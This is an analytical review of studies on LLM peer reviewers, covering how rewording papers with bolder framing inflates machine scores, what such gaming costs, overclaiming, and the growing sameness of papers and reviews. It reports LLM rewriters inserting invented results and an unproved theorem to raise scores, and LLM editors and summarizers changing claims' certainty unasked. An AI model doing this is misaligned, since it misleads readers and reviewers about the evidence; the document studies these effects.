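Reviewers are supposed to care about clarity because readers get more from a well-explained paper. Conference forms often include a mark for presentation, and few people would object if rewording raised only that mark.

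In the experiment with rewritten abstracts, however, marks for soundness and contribution rose more than marks for presentation. A new abstract can't make the research sounder, though it might help a reviewer see that it was already sound. Lin Li and colleagues also used an older language model to measure the abstracts' fluency and found no clear improvement. The abstracts rewritten from a summary, which raised scores most often, were even slightly less fluent. The measure is crude because it captures how predictable the words are, not how well a person understands them.

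Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, provide better evidence that polish isn't the main cause. They had an LLM rewrite 504 ICLR 2026 submissions in different styles, all in correct academic English. Versions with features typical of native speakers scored about the same as versions with features typical of non-native speakers, and none of the six machine reviewers showed a significant preference in the main test. This is reassuring for authors who write in a second language. But all six reviewers preferred confident wording to cautious wording, which suggests that they reward something other than good English.

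The reworded papers may also not have made the same claims as the originals. Yang and colleagues asked three people to compare 30 pairs of original and revised papers without telling them which was which. Only 20 pairs met the study's standard for having the same scientific content. On a scale from 0 to 2, the experimental setup scored 1.93 for similarity, but the main claims scored only 0.97. The team's conclusion that the science stayed the same and only the framing changed seems too generous. Reviewers are supposed to judge a paper's claims, so a paper that claims more from the same data has changed in a way that matters. The 38% figure from the abstract experiment has a similar problem, because one of the experiment's three rewordings deliberately overstated the contribution.

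The best test would be to have human experts score both versions without knowing which was which. If they also preferred the reworded papers by a point, the machine's reaction would look reasonable. None of the three studies did this, and machine and human scores agree too weakly to show indirectly whether experts would share the preference. In *Review Arcade*, the most consistent model's scores had a correlation of 0.28 with human scores, about the same as the 0.26 between two human reviewers, but the model had the advantage of being compared with whichever human score came closest. The best combination of model and prompt missed the average human score by 0.65 points on the five-point scale, hardly better than the 0.68 from guessing 2.5 every time. In pairs of one accepted and one rejected ICLR 2026 paper, the AI scores collected by Baumann and colleagues ranked the accepted paper higher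 71% of the time, compared with 82% for human scores.

Machine scores also respond too little to some things that should matter. *PaperAnchor* (2026) planted five wrong numbers in the text of recent papers, each contradicting the rest of the paper. For every machine reviewer, more than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, yet the scores fell only a little. If a reviewer barely penalizes false numbers, a higher score after rewording is weak evidence that the paper has improved.

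### What rewording costs

In the experiment by Lin Li and colleagues, rewording the abstract of a ten-page conference paper took about five minutes and cost about $1. Ming Li and colleagues spent $29,166 on 4,080 full-paper rewrites and more than 42,000 reviews, or about $7 per paper with around ten reviews each. Almost any research group could afford that.

Authors with more money may still have an advantage. Lin Li and colleagues spent about 17 times their usual budget on one paper for which their usual search had found no significant improvement. The score had risen by half a point with the usual budget, and it rose by about another point with the larger one. They conclude that richer authors could raise their scores more reliably.

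A single paper, chosen because the cheaper search had failed, can't show how much extra spending usually raises a score. Other results suggest that the benefit shrinks quickly. Yang and colleagues saw most of the improvement in the first few rounds, and Ming Li and colleagues found diminishing gains after the second rewrite. Spending 17 times as much also means spending only $17 instead of $1, so unequal budgets probably matter less than whether authors know about the tactic and are willing to use it. Budgets could matter more if venues adopted expensive reviewing systems, because an author would have to pay for dozens of reviews to practise against a similar system.

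Knowing which model a venue uses also helps an author raise the score. On a subset of papers, Yang and colleagues measured an average gain of 1.42 points when the same model guided the revision and reviewed the result, and 0.88 when a different model reviewed it. The gains varied widely between models. Papers revised with GPT-5-mini gained 0.93 points when Sonnet 4 reviewed them but only 0.13 when Sonnet 4.5 did. In the abstract experiment, rewording succeeded less often when the reviewer changed, but the successful papers gained about as much as they did with the original reviewer. An author who guesses the wrong model would therefore usually still gain something, but much less reliably.

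### Newer models and more elaborate reviewers

Most of the reviewers in these experiments were small or older models, and each wrote its review from a single prompt. Rewording might have less effect on a multi-stage system like AAAI's, because a pass that looks only at the evaluations is less likely to repeat the introduction's claims about them. But one of AAAI's passes judged the paper's story, and the system was weakest on significance, where framing probably matters most. No published experiment appears to have tested rewording on that system.

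Ming Li and colleagues tested somewhat newer models as reviewers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and found smaller effects, though they also made more modest changes to the papers. Making one aspect of a paper's framing more favorable raised scores by an average of only 0.16 points out of 10, and some reviewers gave certain favorable versions lower scores. The gain from combining six favorable changes was substantial when Claude Opus 4.8 did the rewriting and close to zero when GPT-5.5 did. Asking the reviewers to be strict lowered scores by 1.36 points on average but didn't consistently make them less sensitive to wording, so a conference that responded to gaming this way would mostly get lower scores.

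Some fairly recent models are still easy to influence. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues compared confident and cautious versions of the same paper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted only the confident version in 21.0% of cases and only the cautious one in 2.8%. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 5.6% and 1.0%. The two models were the defaults in their companies' chatbots at around the same time, so how much an author gained from the same wording could depend on which chatbot the reviewer used.

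There is little evidence about the models of late 2026. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) tested the effect of deleting a paper's statements about its limitations and negative results, a change that authors might expect to help. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed 21 papers with these passages removed, and the same papers with an equal amount of background text removed instead. The models' rankings of the two versions differed by between one and two percentile points, which could easily be chance. If anything, the papers did slightly worse without these passages. The test was small and covered only a single deletion, whereas the gain of 1.21 points came from repeated search.

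Guo also found that replacing a model with a newer version can change scores more than any rewording has. On 183 randomly chosen ICLR 2027 submissions, Claude Opus 4.6 gave 62% a score on the accept side and Opus 5.5 gave 10%, with no paper moving up. The newer models also used very little of the four-point scale. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol each gave 23 of the 24 papers in the main sample a 2. When a model gives nearly every paper the same score, rewording that makes a slightly better impression may not change the score. An author who tuned a paper on an older model could also find that the venue had switched to a much harsher one.

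But the late-2026 models are fairly consistent, which would help a persistent author. When Guo repeated the reviews, Opus 5.5 changed its verdict on just one of 24 papers. An author testing revisions on such a model could quickly tell whether they had worked. The models' rankings of papers still roughly matched those from human scores, at least as well as an additional human reviewer's would have, so some authors might trust their feedback more than they trusted feedback from older models.

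In *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026) had four recent models, among them GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, review 800 papers with long appendices. About half or more of the weaknesses the models listed drew on the appendix, and almost none came from the opening pages, where authors explain why the problem matters. The models may accept that framing without question, so a bolder introduction could still raise the score. Or they may give it little weight, so rewording it would have little effect. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it didn't change the papers.

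### Do human decisions follow inflated reviews?

A higher score helps directly at a venue like Agents4Science, where LLM scores determined which papers a human expert would read. Yang and colleagues' reworded papers gained an average of 0.60 points on a 6-point scale when Sonnet 4.5 reviewed them under the NeurIPS guidelines, which Agents4Science also followed. If the Agents4Science panel's average score had risen by the same amount, a paper averaging 3.4 would have reached the threshold of 4.0. The panel used other models and specially tuned instructions, so the real gain could have been quite different.

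At most venues, people make the final decision, and how much rewording a paper affects their decisions is largely unknown. Lin Li and colleagues warn that inflated reviews could move some area chairs from rejection to acceptance, but they report no experiment with area chairs. AAAI's machine reviews include no score, so rewording could influence its chairs only through the text of the review. Rewording adds praise more reliably than it removes criticism, so it would probably sway a chair who reads mainly for serious weaknesses less than one who notices the general tone.

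Evidence from real conferences is indirect. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* cites an analysis of meta-reviews, in which area chairs summarize the reviews and recommend a decision. Meta-reviews that appeared to involve an LLM were more likely to recommend acceptance than other meta-reviews of papers with the same reviewer scores. But lenient chairs may use LLMs more often, and the finding doesn't show that anyone had reworded the papers.

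Ghosh and colleagues found signs that the content of machine reviews ends up in the reviews people submit. In samples of ICLR papers with long appendices, 6% to 10% of the weaknesses reviewers listed in the years up to 2024 involved the appendix. The share was 11% for ICLR 2026 and 28% for ICLR 2027, whose reviewers wrote soon after the release of models that criticize appendices heavily. The timing makes it likely that many reviewers took criticisms from an LLM. But some of these reviews may be entirely machine-written, in which case the LLM replaced the reviewer's judgement instead of influencing it. The study also tracks only criticism, whereas rewording mostly increases praise.

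A conference could measure the effect by randomly assigning area chairs to see a machine review of either the original paper or the reworded version, then comparing their recommendations. It could use past submissions, so that the test wouldn't affect whether any paper was accepted.

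## Would papers claim more than their evidence supports?

Authors who expect machine reviewers to prefer confident wording may start to use inflated framing, which means presenting genuine results so that readers draw a stronger conclusion than the evidence supports. It includes exaggerating an idea's novelty, describing a result as if it applied more widely than the study tested, dwelling on favorable findings, and playing down limitations.

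Suppose researchers randomly assign 60 adults with mild insomnia at one clinic to use a sleep app or not. After four weeks, app users fall asleep nine minutes sooner than the others but don't sleep longer or feel less tired during the day. A cautious abstract might read: "Among 60 adults with mild insomnia at one clinic, app users fell asleep nine minutes sooner after four weeks. We found no difference in total sleep or daytime tiredness." An assertive one might read: "Our novel digital treatment significantly improves sleep in people with insomnia, who fall asleep nine minutes sooner. These results demonstrate its potential to transform care."

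The authors could defend each phrase in the second abstract, and its one number is correct. But a reader would probably infer that the app helps people with severe insomnia, that the benefit lasts, and that users feel better the next day. The study didn't test the first two and found no evidence for the third.

This makes inflated framing harder to police than fabrication, which a checker can sometimes expose by comparing the paper with its data. Counting confident words is only a rough test for overstatement. *RIGOURATE* (2026), which measures how far claims go beyond a paper's evidence, found that the most overstated claims used words like "will" and "fully" more often, but words like "show" and "demonstrate" slightly less often.

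### Promotional language before and after LLMs

Scientific writing was becoming more promotional long before LLMs. In 2015, Vinkers and colleagues analyzed 25 million abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. Positive words became more common relative to neutral and negative ones between 1974 and 2014, according to *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth, 2025). *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts* (Millar, Batalo and Budgell, 2022) found that 130 promotional adjectives became more frequent from 1985 to 2020 in 901,717 abstracts of successful grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health.

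Journal papers also became more promotional. Halvorson, Wong and Feeley (2024), in *Increasing Use of Promotional Language in Orthopaedic Surgery Abstracts*, found promotional adjectives in 67.0% of abstracts from 1985 and 92.5% of those from 2020. The average number per abstract rose from 1.1 to 2.6, though part of the increase may be because abstracts in most fields have become longer.

These counts don't show why the language changed. Competition for money and attention is an obvious candidate, but the NIH data cover only successful applications, so they can't show whether promotional language helped applicants win. *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* makes this criticism of most earlier research on grants. Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2023), in *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications*, found similar trends in 2.4 million journal abstracts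 from NIH-funded research and suggested that researchers carry the habit over from their applications. But the same pressures could have affected both applications and abstracts. The same team's study of funding announcements, *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype)* (November 2022), examined whether the NIH itself had encouraged the practice.

Word counts also can't separate justified praise from exaggeration. "Novel" is accurate if the method is new, and "significant" often refers to a statistical test.

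LLMs seem to have accelerated the rise in promotional language. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* estimates that authors used LLMs on at least 13.5% of 2024 PubMed abstracts. In a sample of 17 million papers, Cunningham and colleagues found that promotional words became more common in all 23 fields after 2000, and increased faster from 2023. In the four fields they examined more closely, abstracts with the most AI-typical words had about 30% more promotional words than abstracts with the fewest. This is only a correlation, and it may partly reflect overlap between the two categories, since a word like "groundbreaking" could count as both AI-typical and promotional.

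Cautious wording has also declined. *SciZoom* (2026) compared machine-learning abstracts from before and after LLMs arrived and found that hedging words, such as "may" and "suggest", became 22.8% less frequent, while assertive words stayed about as common. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) reports a similar drop in hedging from about 2024, mostly in abstracts that LLMs had probably influenced. Hedging was already declining in the journal *Science* before that, so LLMs can't be the only cause. These findings also don't show that authors were writing for machine reviewers. Many probably wanted help with their English and accepted the less cautious tone that came with it.

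### Which claims machine reviewers reward

The most detailed evidence on machine reviewers' preferences comes from Ming Li and colleagues, who chose 20 ICLR 2026 submissions from each of six bands of human scores. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each rewrote all 120 papers along six dimensions, once in each direction. For example, they rewrote the novelty claims to be more assertive in one version and more cautious in the other. The study had 4,080 rewrites, of which 2,880 changed a single dimension and 1,200 combined all six favorable changes, sometimes over several rounds. Five models then reviewed the papers: Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

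The table shows the average change in overall score, out of 10, compared with the original paper.

| What the rewriter changed | Favorable version | Opposite version | Score change, favorable | Score change, opposite | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | More emphasis on reported comparisons | Less emphasis on the paper's advantages | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Novelty | More assertive claims | More cautious claims | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
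| Scope | Broader framing | Narrower framing, tied to what the study tested | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Contributions | Listed prominently | Worked into the text | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| Technical style | More formal | Plainer | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
| Vocabulary and sentences | More sophisticated | Simpler | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

The three changes with the largest gaps all concern what a paper claims and how strongly. Vocabulary hardly mattered, so impressive prose alone doesn't explain the results. Even small gaps like these matter near the acceptance threshold. Papers were 12 percentage points more likely to score 6 or higher with assertive novelty claims than with cautious ones, and 13 points more likely with strong emphasis on the evidence than with weak emphasis. The novelty and evidence changes also affected the marks for contribution and soundness more than the mark for presentation,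 the only one that wording alone should clearly affect.

The effects depended on the reviewer. Sonnet 5 often scored rewrites lower than the original paper, by about 0.2 points on average across all twelve versions, so an author facing it might have done best to leave the paper unchanged. It still tended to score the bolder version higher than the more cautious one.

The stricter prompt that Ming Li and colleagues tried told reviewers to require concrete evidence for high scores and not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. It lowered average scores by 1.36 points and widened the gap between the two evidence versions from 0.46 to 0.72 points, although not every reviewer became more sensitive to the evidence.

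Comparing a rewritten paper's score with its original score can mislead, because regression to the mean and the limits of the scale tend to raise low scores and lower high ones. When GPT-5.5 rewrote papers and GPT-5 mini reviewed them, the small group that GPT-5 mini had first scored 4 or 5 gained 1.0 point with bolder novelty claims and 0.1 with more cautious ones. Papers first scored 8 or more lost 0.8 points with bolder claims and 1.8 with more cautious ones. In both groups, the bolder version scored about a point higher than the more cautious one. This difference is more reliable than the changes from the original scores, which would suggest that bolder claims help low-scoring papers and hurt high-scoring ones.

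The averages in the table are less vulnerable to this problem because the team selected papers by their human scores, not their first machine scores. The near-zero results for vocabulary also suggest that rewriting a paper doesn't by itself move the average much.

A more serious limitation is that the rewriters were supposed to make only claims that the paper's evidence supported. The experiment therefore shows that machine reviewers favor assertive claims, but not that they favor unsupported ones. However, the automatic checks covered only things like citations and equations, so some bold versions may have claimed more than the evidence supported. A reviewer that gives a higher soundness mark for emphasis alone also seems unlikely to notice overstated results reliably.

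### Why a penalty for caution matters more

In the table, cautious novelty claims lowered scores by almost twice as much as assertive ones raised them, and scope shows a similar pattern. Macharla Vasu and colleagues found a clearer imbalance when they compared their rewrites with the original papers. All six machine reviewers gave significantly lower scores to the cautious versions, but only two gave significantly higher scores to the confident ones. In a further test with three of the models, adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores from all three, while removing emphasis words significantly affected the scores from only one.

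The imbalance partly reflects how much the text changed. The original papers had 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words. The confident versions had 0.8, while the cautious versions had 13.6, far more than most authors would write. A smaller increase might have been penalized less. But the low starting point also means that authors in this field have few hedges left to remove, so they can't gain much by sounding more confident, while an unusually careful author has more to lose.

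A penalty for caution would also affect more authors than a reward for boasting, which tempts only those willing to exaggerate. The penalty would lower the scores of careful authors, who would have to write less carefully to get the scores they deserve. As more of them did so, the remaining cautious papers would look weaker by comparison.

Some fields would suffer more than others. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found hedges in nearly all abstracts in most fields. Its LLM judge rated claims weakest in the humanities and social sciences, where people's behavior is hard to predict, and strongest in the formal sciences. A machine reviewer tuned on computer science papers could mistake a psychologist's normal caution for a weak result.

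Human readers would probably do more to curb overclaiming than to undo the penalty machine reviewers give cautious papers. A reviewer who knows the field can object that data from a single clinic don't support a claim about everyone with insomnia, and a journal editor can demand narrower wording before publication. Inflated wording also does little to prevent such objections, since rewording wins praise more easily than it removes criticism. Cautious authors can use a rebuttal to explain why a modest claim still matters, unless a machine score has already kept the paper from human experts, as it could at Agents4Science.

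Where people read every paper, both effects should be weaker, though some human reviewers may like confident writing too.

### How LLM editors change claims

Papers may exaggerate without their authors intending it, because LLM editors can change the strength of a claim without being asked. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three LLMs 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, along with feedback from human experts. The LLMs often changed the meaning even when the prompt asked only for grammar corrections. Claude Haiku removed "perhaps" from one student's statement that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars".

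These were argumentative essays, not research papers, and LLMs didn't always make the writing bolder. In a separate experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. Those who relied heavily on an LLM were much more likely to write a neutral essay than those who wrote without one.

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five LLMs, most of them small, paraphrase 397 research findings. Depending on the model, 37.5% to 64% of the paraphrases expressed a different degree of certainty from the original. Across the study's rewriting tasks, most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it.

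Recent OpenAI models can weaken a paper's claims rather than inflate them. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang et al., 2026) asked 12 LLMs to revise 77 paragraphs from papers that predate ChatGPT so that the paragraphs would hold up under peer review. GPT-6 Astra weakened or narrowed 38% of the claims and retracted another 7.9%, compared with 12% and 0.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Astra also added many qualifications that nothing in the paragraph supported. None of the models added such qualifications when asked only to polish the text.

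Two PhD students checked GPT-6 Astra's changes against the full papers and found that the retractions mostly corrected overstatements, but that most of the added qualifications were redundant. Machine reviewers gave the revised paragraphs higher scores, and the scores fell when Liao and colleagues removed only the qualifications. In a small test, human readers found the revised paragraphs harder to read.

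Machine reviewers may dislike general hesitation but reward specific disclaimers, which would reconcile this with the penalty for caution. The cautious papers in the experiment by Macharla Vasu and colleagues hedged throughout without identifying new problems, whereas GPT-6 Astra's qualifications often answered objections that a reviewer might raise. This would also fit Guo's finding that deleting a paper's limitations didn't improve its ranking. If this explanation is right, papers written for machines could combine bold claims about novelty with many defensive disclaimers, since rewriting can increase emphasis and hedging at the same time. Readers would then have to work out which disclaimers mattered.

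Whether papers would overstate their evidence therefore depends on the editing model and on what authors ask it to do. A model that removes unsupported claims could make some papers more accurate.

### What happens to later readers

Many people read only the abstract, so inflated framing there can do a lot of damage. *Expressive Punctuation and Subjective Adjectives in Biomedical Abstracts for Scholarly Communication* cites studies showing that "spin", wording that makes results look better than they are, can change how readers interpret a study. A doctor who read only the assertive abstract about the sleep app might recommend it to a patient with severe insomnia, a mistake that reading the full paper would prevent.

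Press coverage can exaggerate findings further. Belem and colleagues cite research suggesting that the media inflate around 30% of scientific findings. LLMs could make this worse. When Belem and colleagues asked LLMs for a version in the style of *The New York Times* instead of a plain paraphrase, the share of outputs that changed the certainty of the finding rose from 48% to 75% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 60% to 75% for a small Gemini model. Journalists may also see more of the inflated papers. *Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations* reports that these publications also get more public attention, though some may contain more important results.

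Readers who ask a chatbot to summarize a paper may also get broader claims than the paper makes. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten LLMs with the original texts. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and prompt. For medical articles, the odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high in LLM summaries as in expert summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch*. One study found that a vein procedure was safe and could be performed successfully in patients with no conventional surgical options left, but DeepSeek called it a "safe and effective treatment option".

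The percentages probably overstate the harm, because Peters and Chin-Yee also counted changes of tense, such as "was associated" becoming "is associated". The models they tested are also old by now, and summaries by Claude models didn't differ significantly from the originals. But asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made overgeneralization about twice as likely, so readers couldn't rely on such a prompt to prevent it. If an abstract already overstates its findings, even a faithful summary will repeat the overstatement.

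Evidence syntheses, which combine many studies to answer one question, are better protected from overstated claims. An expert who pools trials of sleep apps can use the nine-minute difference in the results and ignore the claim about transforming care. Wording alone does little harm here, but selective emphasis can do more. If the authors omit the results for total sleep and tiredness, the expert may never learn that the app failed to improve them.

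The protection also weakens if an LLM writes the synthesis, especially from abstracts. *Generics in science communication* (2026) points out that experts who summarize multiple studies are trained to control for such bias, but LLMs may not detect or adjust for it.

Inflated claims can also discourage further research. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested six leading AI systems on 40 research questions from newly accepted papers and found that the systems overstated what related papers had established. When asked for a judgment, GPT-6 Astra correctly classed 98% of the questions as unstudied, but only 8% of its ordinary answers made this clear. Zyskind didn't test whether inflated claims in papers make the overstatement worse, but they easily could. A researcher planning a larger trial of the sleep app in patients with severe insomnia might ask an AI system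 what is already known, conclude that the question is settled, and study something else.

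## Would papers become more alike?

If machine reviewers reward the same wording in every paper, authors who write for them may end up writing alike. This is one form of homogenization, but papers can also become more alike in structure, subject or method. Two trials of sleep apps might share a phrase ("a novel digital treatment"), an order of sections, or a design, such as comparing four weeks of use with no treatment. Evidence of one kind of similarity is not strong evidence of the others. Some kinds also matter more than others. Shared phrases mostly make papers dull to read, but if every trial lasts only four weeks, researchers won't learn whether the benefit lasts longer.

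### How alike machine reviews are

Authors are likely to converge only if their reviewers reward similar things. Baumann and colleagues therefore measured how similar reviews are to one another. They used an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar content and language get similar lists. Cosine similarity treats these lists as arrows and measures how closely two of them point the same way. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Two reviews can score high because they raise the same objection or because they phrase different objections in the same way.

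The team first compared the ICLR 2026 reviews that Emi's detector labelled fully AI-generated with all the conference's other reviews. Then they had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 of the papers.

| Reviews compared | Human reviews (in the first two rows, all reviews not fully AI-generated) | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Real reviews of different papers | 0.467 | 0.486 |
| The same, reviews of similar length only | 0.471 | 0.480 |
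| Simulation, different papers | 0.470 | 0.646 (GPT), 0.553 (Claude) |
| Simulation, same paper | 0.811 | 0.882 |
| The same, weaknesses and questions only | 0.658 | 0.835 |

The difference is tiny in the real reviews, and about half of it disappears among reviews of similar length. It is much larger in the simulation, but probably exaggerated, because every AI review followed the same prompt and template and ran to about 1,300 words, three times the length of a typical ICLR review. Real reviewers use many prompts and edit the output. But the difference grew when the team left out the summaries and strengths, so the reviews aren't alike only because they describe the same paper.

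A more direct approach is to count shared criticisms. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, used an LLM to list the problems each review raises and match them across reviews of the same paper. At ICLR, two reviews of a paper shared an average of 12.0% of the problems on the shorter list in 2026 and 21.3% in 2027. Reviews listed about as many problems as before, but a third review added an average of 5.46 new ones, down from 6.12.

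Two reviews that a detector flagged as LLM-written or LLM-edited overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. Similar phrasing explains little of this, since having an LLM polish older human reviews raised their overlap by only half a point. But overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Some of those reviewers may have used an LLM undetected, or something else may have changed. Gusev doesn't claim that LLMs caused the overall rise of 9.3 points, though flagged reviews account for 5.6 of them.

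Outside computer science, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, studied reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They paired each criticism from one reviewer with each criticism from another and counted how many pairs made the same point. For two AI reviewers, 21% of pairs matched, compared with 3% for two humans. Part of that gap arises because the AI reviewers raised about four points each and the humans about nine. If two reviewers have one point in common, that gives one match in 16 pairs when each raises four points, but one in 81 when each raises nine.

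An AI reviewer and a human matched in about 5% of pairs, barely more often than two humans did. Replacing one human on a panel with a machine therefore reduces variety only slightly, and authors would face a shared pressure mainly where machines write most of the reviews.

How much reviews vary also depends on the design of the machine reviewer. *ScholarPeer* (2026) reports a diversity score of 0.43 for human committees, 0.31 for its own multi-agent system, and 0.01 to 0.02 for models fine-tuned to write reviews. Variety could also shrink over time. *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) found that models trained on AI-written reviews gave a narrower range of ratings.

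### What happened to 60 rewritten papers

To see how authors might respond to AI reviews, Baumann and colleagues had an LLM rewrite each paper using its review, aiming for a score of 10 on a scale from 1 to 10. They tried four prompts, two rewriting models and three reviewing models. A single rewrite cost about $0.25 and raised scores by an average of 0.45 points. Repeated revision raised them more.

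The rewritten papers also became more alike. The average similarity between the abstracts and introductions of two papers rose from 0.497 to 0.529.

The statistics behind this result are weaker than they look. Sixty papers make 1,770 distinct pairs, but the study reports 6,903, and neither the main text nor the appendix explains why. Pairing papers separately within four sets of rewrites, one with 60 papers and three with 59, gives exactly 6,903 pairs. The team used four prompts, so it may have done this, in which case most papers entered the calculation four times.

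The pairs aren't independent, because each paper belongs to many of them. One oddly written paper affects dozens of comparisons. The study's significance test treats all 6,903 pairs as separate evidence, so it greatly overstates the precision of the result. The direction of the result is probably still right, because 60 papers can form 30 pairs with no paper in common, and an effect as large as the reported one would be very unlikely to arise by chance even with only 30 comparisons.

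The papers covered the same 60 research projects before and after, so the rise in similarity came almost entirely from wording and framing. It provides no evidence that authors would choose more similar projects.

Some rewrites changed more than presentation. The team inspected five papers whose scores had risen by at least a point and found mostly stylistic changes, but one paper had gained a section of invented results and another a theorem without a proof. A third had a new section answering the reviewer's questions. Such sections could easily spread if they raised machine reviewers' scores.

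The experiment also had no neutral comparison, such as a rewrite by an LLM that only corrected the English. LLM help can make texts more alike even when no reviewer is involved. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarizes experiments in which people who wrote essays with an LLM produced less varied work as a group, and people who used an LLM's ideas wrote better stories, but the stories were more alike. Some or all of the convergence among the 60 papers might therefore have happened without any attempt to please a reviewer.

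The changes in vocabulary might help tell the two apart. On average, the rewrites added 52 hedging words per paper, such as "may" and "suggests", and removed 29. They added 34 emphasis words, such as "strong" and "robust", and removed 23. The study reports increases of 78% and 45%, but these percentages compare words added with words removed, not total use before and after.

*SciZoom* found that hedging in published machine-learning abstracts has been declining since LLMs arrived. If ordinary LLM editing removes hedges and rewriting against a critical review restores them, a future rise in hedging would be some evidence that authors were writing for machine reviewers. The evidence would be weak, since human reviewers also push authors to qualify their claims.

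### Wording and structure in published papers

There is plenty of evidence that LLMs have changed scientific vocabulary. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak and colleagues estimated how often each word would have appeared if earlier trends had continued, and inferred LLM use from the excess. They estimated that LLMs were used in at least 13.5% of abstracts in 2024, which is about 200,000 papers according to Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT drives rise of ‘flowery language’ in journal abstracts*.

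The trend continued in 2025, at least in civil and environmental engineering. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* tracked a few common words that LLMs favor, such as "enhance" and "address". The share of abstracts containing them was 13 percentage points higher in 2024 than in 2022 and, with a slightly different set of words, 25 points higher in 2025.

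Whole phrases have spread too. *SciZoom* found 10.3 times as many uses of "existing methods often" in machine-learning abstracts from the LLM era as in earlier ones. The later collection is 1.68 times as large, so the phrase became about six times as common.

Word counts are an unreliable measure of how alike papers are, partly because authors learn to avoid conspicuous words, as *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) points out. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that "delve", the most notorious of these words, peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025. Of the 14,484 common words it tracked, 796 surged after 2022 and 199 declined. The variety of words within papers showed no break in 2022, but papers could still have converged, since every author could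 use the same varied vocabulary.

In *More of the same?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) looked for passages with closely related meaning in different papers. For each year and each of eight fields, they compared 300 papers with 3,000 from the previous five years. They kept the comparison set the same size so that the growth of the literature couldn't produce extra matches. The share of text that resembled recent work averaged 0.43% from 2015 to 2020 and reached 1.34% in 2025, when a quarter of papers had at least one such passage.

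The increase began in 2021, before ChatGPT, so LLMs can't be the only cause. Nearly 99% of the text still had no match. The study also found some convergence beyond wording. An LLM classified 139 pairs of passages from 2025 as making essentially the same scientific point, more than five times the yearly average before 2021. But two papers can make the same point in a passage without sharing a main idea, and many papers need to restate the same background.

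Paper structure has converged far more, and for longer. Bekkerman and colleagues examined about 438,000 computer science papers and found that the share following a standard seven-section order rose from 1% in 2015 to 19% in 2025. The share following a looser five-section order rose from 25% to 55%. The trend was well under way before 2022 and didn't visibly change afterwards. Authors were already adopting a common template when people reviewed nearly all of their papers.

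### Subjects and methods

The best-known evidence that AI narrows science concerns the topics scientists study. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, analyzed 41.3 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations, according to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*. But AI adoption was also associated with a 4.63% reduction in the collective range of topics studied and 22% less engagement between scientists.

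This isn't evidence about machine reviewers. Physics World reports that the papers date from 1980 to 2025 and cover six natural sciences, so "AI use" includes research methods that long predate chatbots. A biologist who trains a neural network to sort cell images counts as an AI user even if she writes every word herself. Such methods need a lot of data, which may draw researchers to subjects where data are plentiful.

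Field-wide trends give little sign that LLMs have narrowed researchers' choice of topics. Bekkerman and colleagues found that topic diversity stayed almost flat in physics and mathematics. In computer science, it fell steadily from 2015 as researchers crowded into areas like deep learning, but the decline slowed slightly after 2021.

Standardized journal formats caused most of the apparent sharp narrowing of topics in health and life sciences after 2022. Most of the narrowing disappeared when the team removed 105 stock phrases used in license notices, contributor statements and similar boilerplate.

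These results are compatible with the growing number of matching passages that Doron-Arad and Mossel found. Randomly chosen pairs of papers have so little in common that a few more matching passages barely change their average similarity.

Simulations suggest that machine reviewers could affect which subjects get published. *Homogenization or Epistemic Pluralism*, a conference abstract from August 2026, describes simulated review panels based on data from a large computer science conference. As the share of LLM reviewers grew, accepted papers shifted toward applications and away from foundational and critical work. The abstract gives no figures, so it is unclear how large the shift was. If the shift is real, authors would eventually have a reason to change what they study as well as how they write.

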